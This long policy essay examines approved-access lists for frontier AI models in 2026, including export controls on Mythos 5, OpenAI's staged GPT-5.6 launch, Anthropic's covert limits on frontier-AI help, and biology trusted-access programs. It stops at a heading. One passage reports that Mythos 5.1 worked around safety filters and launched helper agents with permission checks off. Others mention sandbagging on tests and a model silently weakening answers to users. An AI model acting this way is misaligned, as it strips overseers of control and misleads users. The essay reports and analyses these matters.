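On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and government agencies. His letter kept the license requirement but exempted the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would end up with someone else, and had found the safeguards appropriate. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

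The annex is not public. Anthropic described the organizations only as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* reports that a source told Reuters many of them were already in Glasswing. In the same story, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

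The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, search for security risks and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models, along with technical staff and significant computing power.

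After June 30, the legal rule that had created the approved list no longer applied, and no one needed a license for Mythos 5. But the model remained available only to approved US organizations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to readmit other Glasswing partners. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from allies and that Commerce could still withdraw access.

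The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that had to wait for access. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but the European Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until September. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes part of the delay to long negotiations over the nature and scope of the access, so the export directive was not the only cause. Even so, an approved American company had already had Mythos 5 for more than two months.

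### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its new GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got the models through Amazon's cloud service.

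Accounts differ on how much power the government had over the list. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The Next Web (2026), again citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. The two arrangements may have the same effect in practice, because a developer that wants permission for a wide launch is unlikely to admit a customer the government dislikes. It isn't known whether officials objected to any names.

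Quartz (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the models and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The first customers therefore had a head start of about two weeks.

### Gold Eagle

In July the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The White House announcement (2026) describes a system for collecting reports of flaws, checking them and deciding which to fix first. It does not mention approving who may use a model.

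CNBC's sources described a much more powerful body. According to Quartz, one of them told CNBC that Gold Eagle would have authority to decide which partners got new models, and that companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into a launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* took this to mean that the government now had to approve the partner lists of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programs. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

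The executive order's text supports the White House on Gold Eagle itself. The clause creating the clearinghouse covers only software flaws, and the joint choice of trusted partners is in a different section. But "entirely" is hard to believe after June, when Lutnick's letter came with a list of approved users and OpenAI narrowed a launch at officials' request.

Under Anthropic's October rules, the government helps review applications for the top tier, which suggests that neither account was quite right. If CNBC's sources were describing a plan for the government to approve every partner, it doesn't seem to have fully carried out that plan.

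### The unpublished framework and the September accord

On August 4 officials showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that officials did not plan to publish it and that companies that weren't invited did not know what was in it. It was also unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether a foreign government could be one.

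What is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources, many of them cited by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, they keep it in a secure environment that logs all access, and their employees' use of it is limited. These restrictions have a safety benefit because they address the risks of companies using unreleased models internally, which earlier proposals often ignored. However, a developer may lose some use of its best model for a month.

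The day before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the administration to request the standards and legal authority for restricting models, and a way for companies to present evidence and appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). On September 9, a coalition of advocates was still asking the President to release the framework, in a letter published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

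On September 29, Trump signed a separate accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In October he created a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Because the commission enforces competition law, its chairman is well placed to ask whether an approved list harms competition. The task force also had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

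The accord is nonbinding, and it had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on December 3. Each company now has until December 31 to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor, with no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

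These deadlines concern how developers supervise their own models. None is for publishing the August framework, the criteria for trusted partners or a list of those partners. The new schedule therefore didn't help a security vendor that wanted to become a trusted partner in December.

### What an approved list does to competition

The Mythos 5 list gave an official advantage to many firms that Anthropic had already chosen for Glasswing. This was reasonable given the hurry, because those firms had already been using the model for defense. But a vendor that Anthropic had overlooked in April now had to satisfy the government as well as Anthropic.

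The value of being on a list depends heavily on how long others must wait for access. The fictitious firm from the first section earned an extra $3 million for each month of head start, so twelve days with GPT-5.6 would be worth about $1.2 million to it. A vendor that could not get Mythos 5 until Anthropic opened applications on October 6 waited about 3.4 months, and an approved rival would have gained about $10 million in that time at the same rate. Nobody has measured the real figures, and some vendors may have gotten access sooner.

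Firms outside the list could not tell how long they would wait or what might shorten the wait. The senators warned that customers would "plan around that uncertainty" by keeping American models out of important work or by adopting Chinese ones. They pointed out that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 directive. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Even approved firms face some of this uncertainty, since Lutnick could remove them at any time.

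Without published criteria, the obvious way for a company to improve its chances is to talk to officials. Within weeks of the order, A&O Shearman advised infrastructure companies to consider approaching the agencies "to position themselves for trusted-partner designation". Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* urged more caution, because partners might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to ongoing collaboration.

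Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, predicted in June that companies would "perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut", and would spend resources on political favors instead of better products. The lawyers' advice shows that the incentive was real, but there is no public evidence that any firm got onto a list through political ties. An infrastructure company that explains to CISA why it needs the model may also be giving officials information they lack.

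Large developers also have more resources to devote to getting approval. Anthropic could offer the government staff and computing power, and OpenAI could send engineers to Washington. A lab with 40 employees would struggle to do either. Only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, according to Nolan's source, and smaller labs worried that such talks would shape the market in favor of the firms that took part.

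Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The label fits the legally binding June directive better than the August framework, which developers can decline. After the June directive, though, they may not feel free to do so. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if a statute grants that power and the process is transparent and fair.

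David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected for a different reason, arguing that restricting American models would help China win the AI race. The evidence was mixed. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones, but the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which at least matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on one independent benchmark. As Chinese models catch up, restrictions on American models do less for security and more harm to American firms that are not on the list.

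Some of the secrecy is justified. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that developers might "game" the benchmarks to escape regulation, for example by making a model do badly on a known test. Keeping the tests classified makes that harder. The argument is much weaker for keeping the rules for choosing partners secret, since a firm could not easily pretend to be a hospital network.

### The omission of open-weight models

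The August framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government has given no safety reason for leaving them out, so this isn't a safety exemption in the usual sense. It could help or hurt the companies that make them, and Nolan reports both views.

On one view, open-weight developers benefit from the omission because they avoid a month-long review, limits on their own staff and talks about which customers get access first. A month could matter to a company trying to catch up with the leaders. The advantage is limited, however, because the framework is voluntary and reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, so most open-weight developers would have had nothing to submit. The omission matters most to an American company with an open model near the frontier, since Chinese developers were unlikely to hand their models to the NSA in any case.

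The other view is that open-weight developers are at a disadvantage because customers may prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. A review would matter most to cautious buyers such as banks, hospitals and government contractors, which may treat it as an endorsement even if it only tested the model's hacking ability.

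Buyers' behavior in June fits the first view better. Use of Chinese open models surged on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, while the government was restricting American models. But Axios attributed the surge to efforts to cut costs, and it came before the framework existed, so it is weak evidence about the value of a seal. Nobody seems to have compared what regulated and unregulated buyers chose before and after August, which would be a better test.

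Leaving out open-weight models also weakens the security case for the framework. Officials can ask the developer of a closed model to give defenders access first and to withdraw access later. Neither is possible once a model's weights are published, so a review before release would be more valuable for a dangerous open model than for a closed one. Letting open-weight developers volunteer for review would solve part of this problem and give them the same chance at a seal of approval, but it would not affect Chinese labs that chose not to participate.

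## Anthropic's limits on using Claude to build rival AI models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it limited how much the model would help customers build advanced AI models. Anthropic's own researchers kept using the same underlying model. The company had in effect exempted itself from its rule, without having to qualify the way a security vendor must to join Glasswing.

### The original limit

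Anthropic's launch announcement named three subjects on which Fable 5 would hand a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A fourth subject appeared only in the 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. For requests "targeting frontier LLM development", Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

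The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. Anthropic's examples of restricted work included building systems for a new model's first and largest stage of training, building infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity while it worked, or retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

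Anthropic said it set the limits because recent models could speed up their own development. It worried about the overall pace of AI development, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It particularly worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

Anthropic also said that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The consumer terms, which the essay quotes, forbid using Claude to develop "any products or services that compete with our Services", including by training any machine learning model. Read literally, that could cover almost any AI research. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Fortune such bans are standard in the industry. Terms of service stop only people who intend to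 follow them, and Anthropic wanted a technical limit that would also stop those "most willing to violate these terms". The new limit therefore had a safety reason, but it also enforced a ban that Anthropic had written to stop competition.

### The reaction and the reversal

Researchers began to object within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure looked more like a way to maintain Anthropic's competitive position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the measure greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the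 nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic let itself use the top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried.

Anthropic apologized on June 10 and promised to make the limit visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Customers who connect their own software to the model would get a refusal that gave the reason, unless they had opted in to automatic rerouting.

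*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. One reader of Lambert's newsletter complained that the filter had flagged a question about an obscure machine learning paper from 2012.

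Anthropic revised the system card the next day. The new passage has no traffic estimate and no longer mentions models that speed up their own development, but it keeps the concern about other developers' safeguards. Elsewhere, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading. That label is weak evidence about the motive, since a safety measure aimed at competing developers could have the same name.

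A spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with the United States, for instance by optimizing their own chips. That reason fits the choice of chip design as an example better than the general worry about pace does. But Anthropic's filter applied to American universities too.

Anthropic's reversal addressed the secrecy but left the exemption in place. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert had lost more trust over the silent manipulation than over the restriction.

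### The rule in the latest models

It is unclear whether the filter still exists. In September, Anthropic described the safeguards on Fable 5.1 as covering high-risk fields "such as biology and cybersecurity". The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model don't mention a limit on helping customers develop AI, and the June section on new safeguards is gone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November 9, likewise describes Fable as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic may have removed the limit, or it may have stopped describing it because it was no longer new. It doesn't seem to have made an announcement either way. The contract ban is separate, so removing the filter would not have lifted it.

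Academics and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, don't appear to have any way to apply for an exemption. Anthropic also limits Fable in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it has application programs for those fields. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that Anthropic should have set up a similar program, with identity checks, for AI researchers at universities and nonprofits. If the filter still works as it did in June, an alignment researcher whose request it flags must use a weaker Claude model or another company's model.

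### What the exemption is worth to Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers used Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, extensively before its release. According to the company, they used it to investigate a new way to steer a model's behavior and strengthen a system for evaluating models, among other things. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period.

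*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study of Anthropic's research by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that by autumn Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so research that is harder to score may have sped up less.

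Rivals have strong models too, so the exemption's value depends on how much more Anthropic's model helps than the best one a rival can use. Nothing above measures that difference, but a made-up example shows how even a modest one can add up. Suppose Anthropic is 6 months ahead of a rival, its model doubles its pace, and the rival's weaker tools raise the rival's pace by half. After a year, Anthropic has done 24 months' worth of work at the old pace and the rival has done 18, so the lead has grown from 6 months to 12. With equally good tools, the rival would also have done 24 months' worth, and the lead would still be 6 months.

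OpenAI and Google can use their own frontier models, so the limit probably had little effect on them. It was a bigger problem for universities, startups and developers of open models, which have no comparable model of their own. Nobody has published evidence that any of them fell behind because of it.

### Howard's proposal

If the danger is that AI will develop too fast, restricting only outsiders leaves the leading developer free to advance. Howard proposed instead that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else be allowed to use it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes.

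That doesn't follow, because the other laboratories could overtake the leader by using its model. The frontier would then advance, the restriction would pass to the new leader, and the old leader could use the new model to catch up. Howard's rule would probably slow the leader, which would have to do frontier work with older models, but it would speed up everyone else. It would do more to prevent one company from getting far ahead than to slow the field as a whole.

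The proposal would also be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide which model ranked first, and a company could avoid the restriction by keeping its best model out of the rankings. If the rule exempted safety research, the leader might also relabel ordinary model-building as safety research, which would be strategic qualification. Someone would have to inspect the leader's internal work to catch this.

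Still, Howard's proposal exposes a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Concern about the overall pace is a reason to limit Anthropic's own use as well, perhaps more than anyone else's, since it had the strongest model. If Anthropic bound only itself, a competitor that kept going could take the lead, which is an argument for a rule that binds all the leading developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down. His call suggests that the concern about pace is sincere, but it didn't bind Anthropic to anything.

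### The case for treating the developer differently

One defense of the exemption is that a developer can monitor its own staff's use of a model much more closely than a customer's. Anthropic does monitor internal use, and in the September system card it reported cases in which Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters or started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These and similar problems occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. Monitoring helps protect against a model that misbehaves, but it doesn't slow down research, and Anthropic could double its pace even if it read every internal request.

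Another defense is that rivals may be less careful. A developer that copies Anthropic's capabilities without its safeguards could indeed do great harm. But the filter screened requests by subject, not by the sender's safeguards, so it treated careful and reckless laboratories alike. Anthropic could reply that it can't easily tell them apart, especially when foreign developers use false accounts. In cybersecurity, it handles the same problem by blocking risky requests by default and letting people apply for access, and it could presumably do that here too.

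Safety researchers also need the strongest model, both to study it and to work faster. This need justifies letting Anthropic's safety staff use it, but it doesn't by itself justify using it to build the next commercial model, and it applies equally to safety researchers elsewhere. The essay on the silent safeguards points out that much safety research, such as training models to be safer or examining their internals, is very close to frontier development. When the limit was invisible, the essay's author and friends in the field couldn't tell whether it would affect their work, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

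The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction on different grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic's reasons might be partly competitive and partly about safety, and thought a company could legitimately keep rivals from using its product against it. In Mowshowitz's view, customers' realistic alternative to a restricted Fable was using Opus 4.8 for everything. This is a good defense of the restriction as ordinary business, but it does little to justify presenting it as a safety measure, and Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for framing it purely as one.

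Mowshowitz also noticed a tension in the system card. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was below the threshold at which its own policy treats automated research as a major risk, yet it considered the model risky enough to keep rivals from using it for their research. The two positions are compatible, because the threshold is very high and a smaller speedup could still do harm. But they mean that customers face restrictions at a lower level of risk than the one that counts against Anthropic under its own policy.

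### Evidence that would tell a safety rule from a commercial one

Anthropic's stated reasons don't show whether the limit is mainly about safety, because a company trying to hold back competitors could give the same reasons. Better evidence would come from how Anthropic treats its own use of Claude to build AI models, and how it treats outsiders who are equally careful.

| Question | What a safety rule would probably include | What is publicly known |
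|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic limit its own use? | Restrictions on its own frontier development, or a point at which it must slow down | The June passage describes none |
| Does it log internal use? | Records of how the model speeds up new models, with someone empowered to intervene | Anthropic monitors for misbehavior by the model |
| Does anyone outside audit that use? | Regular checks by outsiders who can publish what they find | METR has measured the acceleration, with restrictions on access and publication |
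| Can careful outsiders get an exemption? | An application route that depends on safeguards | Routes for cybersecurity and life sciences only |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside audit, but it measured how much AI R&D had sped up, not whether Anthropic obeyed a limit. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic gave the same reason for limiting Fable 5, and the reason is ambiguous in both cases, since whatever would speed up a dangerous rival would also speed up a competitor.

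Even so, the outside check showed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a threshold that its public reporting said it had not reached. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

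## Access to biology models for drug companies and laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict what their public models will do in biology, but both run trusted access programs for vetted researchers. Outsiders who want to use Claude to build AI models have no such exemption to apply for. A cybersecurity vendor can use a restricted model to fix its own code and make its money from something else, so its safety work can at least be separated from its business. A drug company uses a biology model to find drugs, which is its business. The safety element is mostly in the vetting, which therefore helps decide who can compete using the best tool.

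Even a short head start could matter, because a patent generally goes to the first company to file and lasts about 20 years. A company that finds a molecule three months before its rival may shut the rival out. But most of the time and money spent on a new drug goes into clinical trials, where most candidates fail regardless of who found them first.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026, at first only to enterprise customers in the United States. In June it opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Organizations without an Enterprise account could use a workspace that OpenAI managed. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk was using the model to test hypotheses against genomic data, published papers and experimental results.

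At that point GPT-Rosalind was only slightly more capable than OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5 percent to GPT-5.5's 25.1 in medicinal chemistry, 21.6 to 20.4 in genomics, and 63.2 to 55.8 in practical laboratory work. For a company that only had access to GPT-5.5, refusals may have been a bigger problem than the model's lower capability.

By November, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* described two tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as analyzing data and planning experiments, and uses the older 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organizations can use. OpenAI decides which tier an applicant qualifies for, but its help page doesn't explain how. Two competing drug companies could therefore both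 have GPT-Rosalind but have access to different models.

University laboratories in the United States can apply separately through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free seats. The head of the laboratory applies, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university. The plan doesn't include access to the API, which lets customers connect their own software to a model.

### OpenAI's conditions

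OpenAI publishes conditions for two programs. *Request access* sets out the principles for GPT-Rosalind: beneficial use, strong governance, and controlled access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the contract terms for the second, which lets vetted organizations use the company's general models for biology. The table compares the risk each condition addresses with the burden it would probably place on a small firm.

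| Condition | Published for | Risk it addresses | Burden on a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, beneficial research | Both | Weapons work disguised as research | Low |
| Misconduct policy and reporting channels | Both | Staff who notice misuse and stay silent | Moderate, since anonymity is difficult among ten people |
| Controls on insiders | Both | A rogue employee | High, since there are few people to divide duties among |
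| A named person in charge of oversight | Both | Misuse that nobody notices | Moderate, since that person has another job |
| Access only for staff who need it | GPT-Rosalind | Shared or stolen accounts | Low, since there are few accounts |
| Notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse | General models | A slow response to a leak | Moderate |
| Indemnity | General models | Careless handling of access | High |
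| Enterprise or Business agreement | GPT-Rosalind | Little by itself | Low to moderate |

Most of these conditions address real risks, even those that favor large companies. An employee could go rogue, and a company with a security department can watch for that more easily than one without. The agreement is the weakest of these safety measures. It gives OpenAI a known customer and some control over the workspace, but signing a sales contract is little evidence that the customer's scientists are trustworthy.

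The second program's approved uses cover nearly all the research a drug company does, including the development of therapies, vaccines and diagnostics, so few firms would need to change their work to fit them. The governance conditions would be easier to game, because applicants vouch for their own controls and could quickly write a misconduct policy that nobody reads. OpenAI can demand documents before or after approval, and treats a false statement as a material breach of the customer's whole agreement. It has not disclosed whether it has ever caught one.

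OpenAI can suspend access without a refund "in its sole discretion", and can change the terms by posting new ones on its website. These powers let it act quickly if it suspects misuse, but they also make it risky to build a research program around the model.

The indemnity requires the customer to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, including legal fees, if someone uses the customer's access in violation of the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. A big drug company could survive a $50 million claim that would bankrupt a start-up. A start-up with $3 million in the bank can't pay more than that, so the clause protects OpenAI less when the customer is small. That gives OpenAI a financial reason to prefer large customers, even where the biological risk is the same.

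Neither set of published conditions includes a test of how safely the applicant's laboratory handles dangerous organisms. This is partly defensible, because good laboratory practice doesn't stop a scientist who means harm, and many users work only on computers. But good practice does reduce the chance of an accident with something the model helped to make, and separate rules on pathogen research may not cover every private laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company does consider "biosafety and security controls" in a third scheme, for select institutions that have service agreements with it and apply through their account representative.

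Approved organizations may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work. They can't build it into products for customers, which would give people OpenAI hasn't vetted access to the model. The restriction makes sense for safety, but it affects companies unequally. Drugmakers can use the model for their main business, while companies that sell them research software can't offer it to their customers. OpenAI sells its own research software, Rosalind Workbench, which approved users can combine with the model.

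### Anthropic's biology safeguards

At its launch, Claude Fable 5 sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter that cut these diversions by about 85 percent. Fable would answer questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable was not yet usable for professional drug development.

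Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biology that was not available anywhere else. Intent is also hard to judge from a request, because a capable attacker can describe dangerous work in the same terms a drug researcher would use. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

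Anthropic first used a very broad filter because refining it would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That was reasonable if the danger was as great as its tests suggested, though the filter held biologists back while programmers got the new model at once. This reasoning explains why Anthropic blocked biology, but it doesn't show which users should have received access first.

Anthropic gives professionals access to Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Mythos is the same model as Fable, with safeguards designed for research and development. On August 27, Anthropic wrote that it was setting up the program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 so far, and that the company was coordinating with the government to admit others in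 the US and abroad.

Neither announcement gave the number of participants, their names or the criteria for choosing them, and the current number doesn't seem to be public either. By November, approved organizations could use the newest version, Mythos 5.2, through the life sciences and cybersecurity programs, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2 cost the same as Fable 5.2, so the barrier to using it is approval rather than price.

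The criteria may resemble those Anthropic used in 2025. It let some users work without the filters it had then, after checking that their organization was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. Those tests track the risk of misuse fairly well. If Anthropic still applies them, though, it could still choose a famous drug company over an unknown one, because a famous company's legitimacy takes minutes to check.

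### What Mythos adds

Many drugs work by binding to a target in the body, and designing a molecule that binds tightly is an early step in developing them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein design tools and sent its designs to two outside organizations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. On three targets, the best designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in public competitions, although on one of these, a competition entry that attached to a different part of the target bound about as tightly.

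To get ten designs that bind, a laboratory needs to test about 20 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 80 at 12.5 percent. At a hypothetical price of $200 per test, the higher success rate cuts testing costs from $16,000 to $4,000. That saving matters much less to a drug company than the weeks it might gain.

This overstates the exemption's value, because an excluded company can use the same open-source tools with Opus 5 instead of falling back on typical methods. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how Opus 5 did on the 12 targets. The gap between the models is probably large, since Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent and Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, but that test isn't specific to drug design.

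### A ten-person start-up

Suppose a ten-person start-up designs antibodies against a dangerous fungus. It has an excellent biosafety record but no enterprise agreement with any AI company. If it asks Fable for help designing an antibody, the request goes to Opus 5, because molecular design is one of the blocked subjects.

The start-up can apply for OpenAI's general models through Trusted Access for Biology Research. It needs no signed agreement, since OpenAI's standard online terms apply to customers without one. Its research fits the approved uses. It makes its head of research responsible for oversight, writes a misconduct policy, and has one employee approve accounts and another review them. If all this takes 80 hours, that is 5 percent of the company's working time for a month, compared with 0.005 percent for a company with 10,000 employees.

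To request GPT-Rosalind, the start-up also needs at least a Business agreement. OpenAI's November help page doesn't mention the managed workspace that OpenAI offered in June to organizations without an Enterprise account. The start-up's representative must pass a government ID check and provide basic information about the business. The lack of an enterprise agreement is therefore inconvenient but doesn't prevent the start-up from applying. It is less certain which tier the start-up would get. If OpenAI approves it only for Discovery and a large competitor for Research, the competitor gets the GPT-6 model and the start-up gets the older one. The start-up may never learn which of its answers led to the lower tier.

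A laboratory's biosafety record is probably its best credential, but it helps very little because the OpenAI program that lists biosafety as a consideration requires a service agreement and an account representative.

The start-up can also apply to Anthropic's program, but it can't judge its chances because the criteria aren't published. Being in Boston helps, since an identical company in Lyon could not have gotten Mythos 5.1 at all in September. Location is somewhat related to risk, because a foreign applicant may be harder for US officials to check and to prosecute if something goes wrong. But it is a crude measure, because a French laboratory can be more careful, and so less dangerous, than an American one.

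Anthropic's help for scientists doesn't solve the problem either. Its 10,000 free or discounted seats are for academic and nonprofit laboratories. Any researcher may apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a project, but the credits don't give access to the blocked subjects.

### Complaints about unequal access

About nine days after GPT-Rosalind's launch, the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani advocacy group, asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) who gets to define a "legitimate" user and how researchers outside Western institutions would get fair treatment. It also relayed calls from unnamed experts for stronger government oversight. It didn't identify any researcher whom OpenAI had turned away.

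OpenAI resolved part of this complaint in June, when it opened access so that a company in Lahore can now apply. But a university laboratory in Ohio can still get free seats through the Academic Plan, while one in Lahore needs a commercial agreement. This difference has no obvious safety reason, because OpenAI already accepts that it can vet organizations abroad. It may simply reflect how much OpenAI wants to spend on free seats.

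OpenAI has described its approach to dual-use biology as conservative and acknowledged that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes. Starting with narrow access is sensible because a developer can admit an excluded laboratory later, but can't take back help it has given to someone building a weapon. This argument gets weaker as the developer gains experience with vetting, and it doesn't justify keeping the criteria for Mythos or the Research tier vague.

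### Anthropic's own drug research

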